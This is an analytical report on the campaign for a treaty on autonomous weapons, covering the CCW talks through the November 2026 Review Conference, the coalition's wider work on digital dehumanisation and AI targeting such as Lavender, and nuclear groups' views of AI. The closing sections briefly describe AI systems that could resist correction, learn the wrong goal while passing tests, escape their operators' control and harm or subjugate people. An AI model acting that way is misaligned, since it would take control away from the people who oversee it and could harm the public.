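Governments had been discussing an international rule on autonomous weapons for twelve years by the time Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out. Stop Killer Robots had got them talking quickly. In May 2013, a month after the coalition's launch, Christof Heyns asked states at the UN Human Rights Council to suspend work on such weapons, and in November the members of the CCW agreed to take up the subject. The coalition then used many of the methods that had worked in the campaign against landmines. Its members briefed diplomats, brought technical experts to Geneva and kept a public count of the governments that wanted a ban.

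### From informal meetings to a rolling text

In their first mandate, CCW members asked only for an informal expert meeting where governments would "discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this field, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The mandate did not commit them to a treaty. They held one such meeting each year from 2014 to 2016, then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. Despite the name, any CCW member can send a delegation, and diplomats do much of the talking. Like the CCW itself, the group decides by consensus.

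In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons, but the principles did not require any army to change its plans. Campaigners hoped the Review Conference of December 2021 would start negotiations. Instead, the members told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022).

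Two years later, states gave the group a more definite task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", and left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group's Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, collected the elements in a "rolling text", a draft he revised as the talks went on. Broadly, it would forbid weapons that armies cannot use lawfully and require human judgement and control over the rest. The first part adds little to existing law, so campaigners cared more about the second, and about a separate ban on systems that target people. Article 36, the group that coined "meaningful human control", accepted in its *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* (2025) that states had no mandate to negotiate, but still thought the drafting worthwhile because agreement on the rules would help any later negotiation that included a broad range of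 countries.

By November 2025, 46 states were ready to negotiate on the rolling text. In a joint paper that the United Nations (2025) circulated that month, supporters called the text "a sufficient basis to fulfil the mandate". But the CCW's annual meeting that year lasted only 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, and produced few decisions, including the dates for 2026.

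The Women's International League, or WILPF, counted over 40 states in favour of negotiating when the March 2026 session began and over 70 when it ended, after a group of African states and others had joined. Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported in August that 66 of them were CCW members. The ICRC called the draft "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a binding treaty. According to a United Nations transcript, the expert group's chairman told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that campaigners accused leading countries of stalling.

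### A majority in New York

Supporters of a treaty, led by Austria, also went to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution. These resolutions are not binding, but they make governments take sides in public. The first, in December 2023, passed by 152 votes to 4 and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The second passed by 166 to 3 a year later and led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, open to countries outside the CCW. In December 2025, 164 states voted for a third, which called on CCW members to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

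The Assembly's disarmament committee went a little further on 29 October 2026, when 163 states voted to ask the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, and nine states abstained (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group founded by Beatrice Fihn, who used to run the nuclear campaign ICAN.

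Support for a treaty is weaker than these majorities suggest. The 2025 and 2026 resolutions sent the matter back to Geneva, where opponents kept their veto, and an "instrument" can be a set of voluntary guidelines. A government could therefore vote yes in New York without giving anything up. The change in the American vote is more informative. The United States supported the 2023 and 2024 resolutions but opposed those of 2025 and 2026, after Donald Trump returned to office.

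### The Review Conference of November 2026

Governments went into the conference with two draft mandates. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by that year's annual meeting (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). A protocol is a binding addition to the CCW, like the one on blinding lasers. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chosen to chair the relevant committee, proposed 30 days over 2027 and 2028. Stop Killer Robots wanted the shorter deadline and warned that a mandate for anything less than a protocol would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject".

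The conference opened on 16 November. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reports that diplomats had expected Russia to object to the long-standing practice of letting observers such as the European Union speak. Russia did object, and the dispute disrupted the first day, according to *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026). Delegates worked around the dispute by talking informally. The United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites NPR's coverage.

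António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, sent a video message asking for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). In 2023 he and the president of the ICRC had asked states to finish negotiating a treaty by 2026, but he was now asking them to begin negotiations.

Published counts of the states that wanted a binding treaty range from 98 to 130 because they measure different things. The count of 98 comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published halfway through the week. The legal news service Jurist describes these states as "supporting or open to negotiating" such an instrument, a weaker claim than the coalition's headline. The coalition gave the count of 130 to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global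 ban on killer robots*. That count covers the whole world, including countries outside the CCW. If all 98 states were CCW members, about three quarters of the CCW's 128 members were at least willing to negotiate binding rules.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how that majority lost. By Thursday evening, delegates had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Some wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol". Nobody seemed able to explain the term, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached.

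Supporters of a treaty kept making concessions into the night. The proposed framework protocol became simply a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that delegates would presume to be a protocol, and then the same instrument without the presumption. At about two in the morning, the draft no longer promised a treaty, but it still said that states would "negotiate" and that the result would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

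The conference ended before dawn on Saturday 21 November. Its members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to Jurist, the expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

| Year | What CCW members asked the talks to do |
|---|---|
| 2013 | "discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" |
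| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The mandate of the expert group on autonomous weapons already used the verb "elaborate" in 2021. Over five years, what the group was to elaborate changed from "possible measures" to "an instrument", which is very slow progress. The verb may matter less than campaigners thought at the time. In 2019, at Russia's request, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention and could vote if consensus failed, while the expert group has neither advantage.

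### Who blocked the treaty

An official report adopted by consensus records what every state accepted, so it is a poor guide to which states objected to what. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, announced a mandate "to begin drafting an instrument" and called it a significant step forward. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reproduces that release beside an extract from the Swiss broadcaster Swissinfo, which names the United States among the states that opposed a mandate to negotiate a ban. The Guardian blamed Russian objections for what it called a collapse, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). In *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026), the Associated Press reported that activists criticized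 both the United States and Russia, but mostly Russia.

These accounts are compatible. Russia blocked openly, holding up the agenda on Monday and refusing the last compromise on Saturday. The United States wanted much the same result and had voted against negotiations three weeks earlier. Russia never gave way, so nobody can tell whether the United States would have used its own veto. In his headline, Løvold blames both countries equally, which goes further than his description of the final night.

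Other governments also benefited from Russia's refusal. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had resisted binding rules alongside the United States. The diplomats were anonymous and may have had reasons to spread the blame. But if they were right, several American allies were working against a binding result in Geneva, even though they had not voted against negotiations in New York. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol.

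A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that even Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria, which sponsored the treaty, had softened their positions at the end for fear of leaving with nothing. Failure might have served them better, because disappointment with the CCW gave Canada in 1996 and Norway in 2006 a reason to start negotiations elsewhere. A two-year mandate instead gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until 2028.

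### Why the coalition stayed in Geneva

Landmine campaigners left the CCW after one failed review conference, and cluster munition campaigners did the same ten years later. Stop Killer Robots was still there after its second failure, in 2026. Staying was sensible for the first few years because diplomats needed somewhere to work out what an autonomous weapon was and what human control over one would involve. They had little idea of either in 2014, whereas everybody knew what a landmine was in 1996. Staying after the 2021 Review Conference is harder to explain, since the main arguments were familiar by then and the members still wouldn't negotiate.

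Part of the reason may have been that too few governments supported a ban. Human Rights Watch counted only 30 that wanted one in 2020. By comparison, about 50 publicly supported a landmine treaty when Canada invited governments to sign one, and Norway's process on cluster munitions began with 46. The campaign on autonomous weapons had 46 governments ready to negotiate in November 2025 and more than 70 the following March. By the autumn of 2026 it had more than either of the older campaigns had when they left the Geneva talks.

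The campaign had no government willing to take the risk that Lloyd Axworthy took in Ottawa. Campaigners can draw people to a conference, but only a government can invite other governments to negotiate a treaty. Rosert and Sauer found no leading state in 2020, and that has changed only partly. Costa Rica hosted a regional conference on autonomous weapons in 2023, and Austria hosted a worldwide one in Vienna in 2024, which 144 countries attended. Both resembled the start of an Ottawa process, but neither host invited the participants back to negotiate a treaty.

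Like the campaigners, many of the states that led in 2026 had experience from the older campaigns. Austria, New Zealand, Ireland and Peru had each hosted a conference in the cluster munition process, and Peru's ambassador wrote the 2026 draft mandate. Norway, which had helped lead the older campaigns, called for "a strong negotiation mandate" but was not one of the seven sponsors of the 2026 proposal. Norway and Canada both belong to NATO, and their leadership in the older campaigns had suggested to other allies that a ban was compatible with the alliance. Belgium is the only NATO member among the seven sponsors.

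The shortage of Western support affects both the treaty's prospects and its effectiveness. When Britain and France accepted the cluster munition treaty, they gave up weapons they owned, which made it harder for others to call those weapons indispensable. A treaty among states that have no autonomous weapons would not put the same pressure on those that do.

The pandemic disrupted the expert group's meetings in 2020 and left it less time to work before the 2021 conference. This may have delayed the campaign by a year, but it cannot explain why governments still failed to agree in 2026, after they had met in person many times since.

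Russia's invasion of Ukraine did more damage to the talks. In March 2022, weeks after it began, Russia refused to accept the expert group's agenda, and delegates had to meet informally, as they did again in 2026. The war also gave armies a practical reason to want autonomy, because a drone that can finish an attack alone keeps working when jamming cuts its link to the pilot. But the 2021 failure came before the invasion, so the war worsened an existing disagreement.

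The military value of autonomy best explains that disagreement. Campaigners had argued with some success that landmines had little effect on how wars ended. Few officers would say the same of software that lets weapons react faster than people or keep flying when their signals are jammed. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before the conference, according to Stanciuc.

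Opposition from great powers cannot fully explain why campaigners stayed in the CCW, since the United States, Russia and China also stayed out of the landmine and cluster munition treaties, and campaigners went ahead without them. The difference is probably that middle-sized allies value autonomous weapons too. A government willing to lead separate talks, as Canada and Norway had done, would have to come from that group, and without one the coalition had no other negotiation to join. Campaigners also had reason to stay because there was always another CCW session to prepare for, and each new mandate came slightly closer to a treaty.

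### A treaty without the great powers, or a vote inside the CCW

After the conference, Løvold wrote that states serious about the problem would have to look elsewhere. A commenter on his article named Paul Hannon, apparently the Mines Action Canada campaigner who had spoken in London in 2013, agreed that there were still ways to reach a treaty but said "they do not lead through the CCW". He added that the CCW had achieved nothing of substance since 1995. That is a little unfair, since it adopted a protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003, though this mainly concerns clearing up after a war.

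A treaty without the great powers could be clear and quick to negotiate. Supporters could ban weapons that target people and limit the rest without making concessions on the wording. It might also influence countries that did not sign, as the Mine Ban Treaty influenced American policy for some years. Members could refuse to make, buy or sell the banned systems or their parts, so manufacturers would lose some customers.

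Critics can point to nuclear weapons, since no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning them or disarmed because of it. Autonomous weapons are similarly valuable to the armies that want them, and they are harder to stigmatise than mines. But many more countries can build autonomous weapons than nuclear ones, so the absence of the great powers is less decisive. A treaty could still bind a good number of possible producers, although more governments would have something to lose by joining.

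The new treaty would also complicate fighting alongside allies, because a member might have to fight beside American forces that used the banned weapons. Governments solved this for cluster munitions with an article on joint operations, which campaigners disliked. With autonomous weapons, allied forces might share software and targeting data, which would make it harder to tell who had used the banned weapon.

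Rosert and Sauer wanted governments to try majority voting in the CCW before leaving it. The conference that adopted the landmine treaty could decide by a two-thirds majority, which in the CCW would be 86 of 128 members. On paper, the 98 states that were at least open to binding rules would be enough. The 66 members that were ready in August to negotiate on the rolling text would fall 20 short, so the result would depend on the more hesitant governments, which are the least likely to challenge the CCW's procedure.

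Russia held up the 2026 conference over who could speak, and it would very likely fight bitterly against any attempt to drop the custom of consensus. It could argue that changing the custom itself requires consensus. Some powers might walk out, which would hurt the older campaign against landmines. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but all of them accepted the weaker rules on mines that the CCW adopted in 1996, and those rules are worth keeping.

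Winning the vote would also achieve less than it seems. A CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, so a majority couldn't impose one on Russia, just as it couldn't impose a separate treaty. Voting inside the CCW would keep the existing forum and perhaps keep the great powers in the talks, which would be useful because delegates from countries that never sign still learn what the others consider unacceptable. But supporters could take the rolling text with them if they left, and most of the experts would travel to Vienna or Oslo as readily as to Geneva.

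The General Assembly offers a route between the two. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria stopped a conference from adopting the Arms Trade Treaty by consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority within a week. The Assembly also convened the conference that wrote the nuclear ban. The Assembly includes every UN member and has settled voting rules, so states would not first have to break a custom of deciding by consensus. The precedent is imperfect, because the United States voted for the Arms Trade Treaty and would presumably vote against this one. Some of the 163 states that supported talks in the CCW also might not support moving them out of it.

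The Assembly or a separate conference looks better than a vote inside the CCW. None of the three would bind unwilling states, but sponsors would put less effort into procedure with either of the first two. The case for waiting is that Russia and the United States might obey a text they helped draft. That case weakened on the night of 20 November, when the two states removed "prohibitions" from the text, or at least watched others do it.

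### The withdrawals from the older treaties

Five neighbours of Russia have left the Mine Ban Treaty, which anyone who takes the Ottawa route now has to take into account. Lithuania had already left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025, the first state to do so. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations under the Mine Ban Treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, but a country at war remains bound until the war ends.

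Sceptics see this as confirmation that humanitarian disarmament works only for countries that feel safe. Finland and Poland had accepted that mines do unacceptable harm to civilians, and that harm had not lessened. But the threat from Russia had grown, and their governments decided that they might need mines after all. Campaigners had counted on the stigma spreading from treaty members to outsiders, but in this region members began to follow the outsiders instead.

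The damage from the withdrawals is limited. About 160 countries remain in the Mine Ban Treaty, and Norway, which also borders Russia, decided in 2025 to stay. The states that left followed the legal procedure and defended their decisions in public, which suggests they took the treaty seriously as law. Ignoring the treaty would have weakened it more. Still, the withdrawals make it harder to tell a nervous government that a ban is permanent.

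They also indicate where a treaty on autonomous weapons would meet resistance in Europe. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine all abstained on the General Assembly's 2024 resolution. A small army facing a much larger one may see autonomous drones, like mines, as a cheap way to hold a border with few soldiers. Brian Wood of Amnesty International warned the coalition in 2013 that it would have to show governments how a ban would make them safer, and its humanitarian case does little to address the security concerns of Estonian or Lithuanian generals.

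The most likely compromise would ban autonomous weapons that target people and regulate those that attack tanks, ships and radar stations. Frontline states could accept most of this, since they mainly fear armoured columns. But when these states left the Mine Ban Treaty, they wanted to regain anti-personnel mines, which are designed to kill people on foot.

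## Stop Killer Robots extends its work to data, policing and targeting software

The CCW regulates weapons in war, so a protocol to it would probably not stop police from using autonomous drones at home. Stop Killer Robots began campaigning on such uses in 2020, when the pandemic had slowed the talks. It later took up software that recommends targets to human officers. By 2025 it treated an attack on a person as the last step in a process that starts when someone collects personal data.

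### Digital dehumanisation

Stop Killer Robots began to broaden its work in November 2020, when it drew up a statement of vision and values. According to its *Annual Report 2020* (2022), campaigners still wanted a treaty against machines that determine whom to kill, but they now also wanted "to counter digital dehumanisation" and to challenge inequalities that technology makes worse. They named policing and border control alongside warfare.

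Campaigners' arguments about race drove much of this expansion. In June 2020 the coalition declared its support for the Black Lives Matter protesters and admitted that it had failed to address systemic racism in its own structures. At its global meeting the following March, the law professor Thompson Chengeta asked whether anyone would have talked about race if a machine, rather than a white police officer, had killed George Floyd. He thought they probably wouldn't have, although race would have mattered just as much (Stop Killer Robots, *Demanding the Future We Want*, 2021).

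Laura Nolan, the engineer who had left Google over Project Maven, outlined the idea of digital dehumanisation in a blog post and discussed it in June 2021 at RightsCon, a conference on technology and human rights, according to Stop Killer Robots' *RightsCon* (2021).

Catherine Connolly gives the fullest definition of digital dehumanisation in Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022). She defines it as a process that reduces people to data and then uses the data for decisions or actions that "negatively affect their lives". The process deprives people of dignity and removes or replaces human involvement and responsibility. Connolly calls the resulting damage automated harm.

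This definition is broad enough to include a bank whose software correctly refuses a loan to someone who could never repay it, because the bank has reduced a person to data and affected his life for the worse. Connolly accepts that automated decisions about people are not always a problem, so the definition alone can't show which ones are wrong.

### From a refused loan to a target profile

Connolly lists the harms from least to most severe. Software may give a student an unfair grade, refuse someone a mortgage or flag an honest welfare claimant for fraud. Facial recognition may lead the police to arrest the wrong person, and an autonomous weapon may kill someone.

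The mechanism is similar at each step. A sensor or database supplies measurements, software compares them with a stored pattern, and a match leads to action. In facial recognition, the measurements might include the distance between the eyes. A weapon might measure a target's heat signature, weight or way of moving, and its stored pattern is called a target profile. With the weapon, nobody reviews the match before it fires.

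This argument contains two separate complaints. One is that software makes mistakes, and more of them about some groups than others. The other is the argument from dignity, which would still apply if the software were better.

Speakers at RightsCon drew a stronger link between policing and war. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, pointed out that teaching a machine to tell apples from oranges is different from teaching it to tell civilians from combatants, who have varied identities and relationships. The result, she said, is "very crude stereotyping" that the machine's makers present as precision. Sarah Shoker, a researcher at the University of Waterloo, gave the example of "military-aged males", a category that can include boys of 15. In such cases the category is at fault, even if the sensor works perfectly. A police system that looks for "suspicious" people has the same problem.

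The new framing also gave the coalition victims to point to, such as people the police had arrested because of a faulty match. SGI (2023), the international arm of a Buddhist movement and a partner of the coalition, wrote that the framing placed the issue in "present-day reality" rather than treating it as futuristic. When 68 campaigners from 29 countries met in Costa Rica in February 2023, digital dehumanisation was a central theme, according to Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots* (2023). But unlike the survivors who spoke for the landmine campaign, who had stepped on landmines, people arrested because of bad software had not been harmed by the weapon being campaigned against.

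### Human Rights Watch's case from human rights law

*A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic, gave the wider agenda a legal basis. Diplomats at the CCW had mostly discussed the laws of war, but human rights law also applies in peacetime. The two organisations argued that autonomous weapons would conflict with six rights and principles in human rights law: life, peaceful assembly, dignity, non-discrimination, privacy and remedy.

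The right to life sets a stricter test for police than the laws of war set for soldiers. Police may use lethal force only when it is necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Human Rights Watch doubts that an autonomous weapon could judge this, or persuade a frightened person to put down a knife. Judging a crowd would be harder, because peaceful protesters may wear helmets or carry mock weapons, and a few people may turn violent while most do not. The existence of these weapons might also deter people from protesting. Developers would probably need mass surveillance to train them, which raises privacy concerns, and victims seeking a remedy would need someone to hold responsible.

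On discrimination, Human Rights Watch cites a study of three commercial systems that guessed people's gender from their faces. For light-skinned men the error rate never exceeded 0.8 per cent. For darker-skinned women it was above 20 per cent in one system and above 34 per cent in the other two. Human Rights Watch concludes that people of colour would face a higher risk of wrongful attack. The study is only indirect evidence for this, because guessing gender is a different task from recognising a fighter, and newer systems may do better. Human Rights Watch also expects some errors to fall mainly on men, since software trained on military records may learn that combatants are male.

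Human Rights Watch wants the treaty to cover law enforcement as well as war, and to ban systems that target people. It also asks governments to negotiate in a forum where they can vote. The CCW does not cover law enforcement, and in practice states cannot vote there, so the wider agenda strengthens the case for moving the talks out of Geneva.

### The pipeline of harm

Stop Killer Robots most recently expanded its mandate from autonomous weapons to AI-enabled targeting, decision-support systems and "the automation of harm by armed actors". Nicole van Rooijen, who became the coalition's executive director in January 2025, announced the change in its *Annual Report 2025*. A decision-support system analyses information and recommends a target or course of action to a person, who then decides.

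Van Rooijen calls the process "the pipeline of harm". It starts when someone collects personal data without informed consent. Others misuse the data for control and feed it into algorithms, which can eventually pick out individuals to attack. The coalition does not claim expertise in every stage, but it wants people who work on civilian and military AI to stop treating the two as separate subjects.

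Lavender, a system that Israel has reportedly used in Gaza, is the example campaigners mention most. The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published the main account of it in April 2024, in an investigation that relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

In the first stage, Israel collects data about people in Gaza. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) says that the organisation has documented Israel's use of four digital tools there, and that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. Human Rights Watch drew on official statements, press reports and interviews, so its findings are not fully independent of the magazine's. It explains elsewhere that mobile phone location, a common kind of data, is imprecise and does not show who is carrying the phone.

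Next, software uses the data to rate people. It starts with people whom intelligence officers already believe to be militants, looks for what their records have in common and scores everyone else by how similar their records are. An Israeli intelligence colonel described this technique in a public lecture in 2023 and said his unit had used it to find Hamas commanders two years earlier. His account is good evidence that Israel uses software to rank people. The magazine's sources made a much larger claim about Lavender, that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

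A rating system can seem accurate and still wrongly flag many innocent people. Suppose that 20,000 of a million adults are fighters, and that the software flags 90 per cent of the fighters and only 1 per cent of the civilians. It will flag 18,000 fighters and 9,800 civilians, so more than a third of the people on the list will be civilians. These figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever the people sought are a small minority.

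Human approval is supposed to catch such mistakes. The magazine's sources said officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew that roughly one rating in ten was wrong. The attack followed, often at night on the family home. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts examined each target independently.

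The two sides agree that a system called Lavender exists and that people took part in the decisions, but they disagree about what it did and how carefully anyone checked its results. Outsiders cannot tell how many deaths followed from a Lavender rating. Stop Killer Robots' *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* rightly attributes its account of hasty approvals to reports instead of stating it as fact.

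Lavender is not an autonomous weapon on either account. The coalition gave two reasons for campaigning on it anyway. The first is that an army could connect such a list to a drone that attacks the people on it. The second is that an attack someone approves without thinking is not very different from one that nobody approves. The second reason is better, because if a treaty covered only weapons that act without human approval, an army could avoid it by employing someone to approve every attack.

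### A moratorium on AI targeting

Governments held their first UN meeting on military AI as a whole in Geneva in June 2026, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). Human Rights Watch joined the coalition in asking for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until, among other conditions, armies kept such systems under meaningful human control and limited their speed and scale to what users could follow.

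Armies want these systems for their speed. In 2025 Britain tested a prototype in Estonia that its developers said cut the targeting process from hours or days to minutes. Human Rights Watch argues that an army that chooses a faster method cannot use lack of time as an excuse for failing to check for civilians. It also warns of automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine even when it is wrong.

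Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American war in Iran in 2026, confirmed that his forces used AI to sift large amounts of data. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes his promise that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". His promise doesn't address the campaigners' question about how much the person making the final decision knows. But the campaigners haven't shown that targeting would be more careful without the software. Tired analysts with incomplete files also choose wrong targets, and a system that searches more records might find a school next to the target. A moratorium would be easier to defend if it clearly exempted software that warns officers not to attack.

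### The organisation behind the campaign

The coalition's leadership changed less than its agenda. Human Rights Watch handed coordination to Article 36 in March 2021, and Richard Moyes, who had helped bring about the cluster munition ban, became coordinator. Mines Action Canada, a landmine group, managed the coalition's money and staff. The coalition registered as a Swiss association in 2023 but only began operating as an independent one in August 2025, with its secretariat in Geneva.

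Van Rooijen had spent more than a decade at the ICRC. According to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* page, head of policy Elizabeth Minor and head of campaigns Clare Conboy had both worked on the nuclear ban. The steering committee did gain one data specialist, the anti-surveillance group Privacy International. It was not among the nine members in the 2025 annual report but had joined by October 2026, along with Norwegian People's Aid and SGI.

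At the end of 2025 the coalition had 301 member organisations in 76 countries. From August to December it received about 1.2 million Swiss francs, of which 721,000 came from donations and 478,000 from grants. It spent 481,000 francs, including 106,000 on staff and 111,000 on media and communications. Including financial income, it had a surplus of 735,000 francs. Five months are too short to judge the coalition's finances, especially if donors paid in advance for 2026. Most of the money came through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation, which had also passed on most of the coalition's funding five years earlier. The accounts do not separate spending on the treaty from spending on the wider agenda.

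### How close the wider agenda comes to alignment

Stop Killer Robots' campaigning on loans, policing and military software does not appear to extend to AI systems that do not do what their makers intend. Its general page on AI, *Emerging tech and AI*, covers smart homes, targeted advertising, police robot dogs, profiling and bias. It doesn't mention systems that pursue goals of their own, resist correction or escape their operators' control. Connolly's paper and the 2025 annual report don't discuss them either. In a post about a peace prize it won in 2020, Stop Killer Robots wrote of "existential threats to humanity, from climate change to killer robots", but it meant the weapons, not AI in general.

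Human Rights Watch has raised concerns closer to those of alignment researchers. In 2025 it warned that weapons that keep learning during use would become less predictable and might reinforce their own biases. In 2026 it argued that tests can show only part of how an AI system behaves, and that engineers who cannot explain its results will struggle to find the cause of a failure. Alignment researchers work on both problems, and they also worry that a system might perform well in tests while having learned the wrong goal.

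The reports about Lavender give an example of that worry. One of the magazine's sources said that the people who trained it had used "Hamas operative" loosely, including civil defence workers. If so, the software learned to find people who resembled civil defence workers as well as fighters, when its users presumably wanted only fighters. An alignment researcher would call this misalignment, while campaigners describe it as bad data and dehumanisation.

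The two descriptions lead to different remedies. Researchers would try to correct the labels and test whether the system had learned the intended distinction. Many campaigners would reject even the corrected system. In June 2026 the coalition signed a joint statement against AI in "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The signatories denied that technical safeguards alone could make such systems safe in current military use, according to CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military* (2026).

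Campaigners can also overlook a technical argument that would help them. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) calls both of Anthropic's limits on military use "ethical red lines", but Dario Amodei had objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because the models were unreliable. Officers unmoved by an appeal to dignity might listen to an engineer who says the weapon will not work.

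The coalition's general principle, "human control over emerging technologies that affect our lives", is broad enough to include loss of control. The coalition may stay away from the subject because of its view of machines. Its campaigners stress how little software understands about the people it sorts, while those who fear loss of control expect systems that understand people well enough to evade their control.

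### More allies and a second demand

The idea of digital dehumanisation gave people outside disarmament a reason to join the campaign. A creative studio wrote for Stop Killer Robots that it saw openings for campaigners on workers' rights, the environment and state surveillance. The June 2026 statement suggests the studio was right, at least about digital rights campaigners. According to CounterVortex's *Rights groups call to end AI in warfare*, more than 200 groups and individual advocates signed it, including Access Now, European Digital Rights and AlgorithmWatch. Such groups know how companies collect and sell data, which few landmine campaigners do.

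Membership figures are weaker evidence, because the coalition grew faster when it had barely begun to use the new framing. It grew by 16 per cent in the year to March 2021, when it had 174 organisations, and then by about 12 per cent a year to reach 301 at the end of 2025.

The drawback is that the coalition, which began by seeking a single ban, now has two demands, and the second, a moratorium on AI targeting, is much harder to define. It would affect systems that armies already use every day. Officials who want to dismiss the campaigners can now say that they oppose all military AI.

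So far the coalition has limited this problem by keeping most of its effort on the treaty. Van Rooijen wrote that a binding instrument remained the primary objective. Stop Killer Robots listed seven papers and statements between June and October 2026, six about autonomous weapons and one about military AI in general. There is also no sign that the second demand caused the disappointment at the Review Conference in November.

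A more serious risk is that governments will use discussions of military AI in general to avoid negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. Since 2023, states have held summits on the responsible military use of AI, which have produced a call to action and a blueprint but no binding rules. Before the summit in Spain in February 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) complained that "unenforceable guidelines" were not enough. Governments that oppose a treaty can still attend these summits and promise to use AI responsibly.

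## Nuclear disarmament groups take up AI

Stop Killer Robots has avoided the fear that an AI system might escape its makers' control, but two leaders of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), the doctors' organisation that started ICAN, addressed it directly. In May 2023 they helped write an article in the medical journal BMJ Global Health that treated the most advanced AI as a possible threat to human existence. Most nuclear campaigners have worried instead that armed forces will build AI into the systems that warn of a nuclear attack and carry the order to launch.

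### The doctors' article

*Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence* (McCoy, Federspiel and colleagues, 2023) began with three harms that follow when people misuse narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. Of its five authors, Ruth Mitchell chaired IPPNW's board and Carlos Umaña was its co-president. The others were two public health academics and an independent consultant on peace and security.

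The first harm was the control and manipulation of people. AI can sort huge amounts of personal data, which helps governments watch their citizens and political operators decide whom to mislead. BMJ Group's *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D* gave elections in Kenya, the United States and France as examples, and counted at least 75 countries besides China that were expanding AI surveillance. The second harm was autonomous weapons, which armies could mass-produce cheaply and use to kill "at an industrial scale", much as in *Slaughterbots*. The third was unemployment. Estimates of the jobs at risk ran from tens to hundreds of millions over a decade, and people who lose their work are more likely to drink heavily, become depressed or kill themselves.

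In all three cases the AI does what somebody wants. The authors then made a separate argument about self-improving AGI, which could learn the full range of human tasks and rewrite its own code. In a passage quoted in Firstpost's *Threat To Humanity*, they warned that it could in theory learn to "surpass any constraints in its code" and develop objectives of its own. It might then harm or subjugate people, deliberately or not, through any connection to the internet, vehicles, robots and weapons. AI safety researchers call this danger loss of control.

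The argument depends on the machine becoming much more capable than the people who built it. *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health*, another medical paper, explains how that might happen. Software that matched a human researcher could work faster than a person and run as many copies at once. If some copies worked on improving AI, the next version would be better at that work too, and abilities might rise very quickly. The pace is uncertain because the work might also get harder as the systems improve.

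In their abstract, the authors "echo calls for a moratorium on the development of self-improving AGI" and call for a prohibition on certain other types and uses of AI. These proposals were narrower than the headlines suggested, and a hospital, for example, could have gone on developing software to read X-rays. BMJ Group announced that the authors had joined calls for a halt to AI research and development, and Firstpost reported a call for a "ban on AI".

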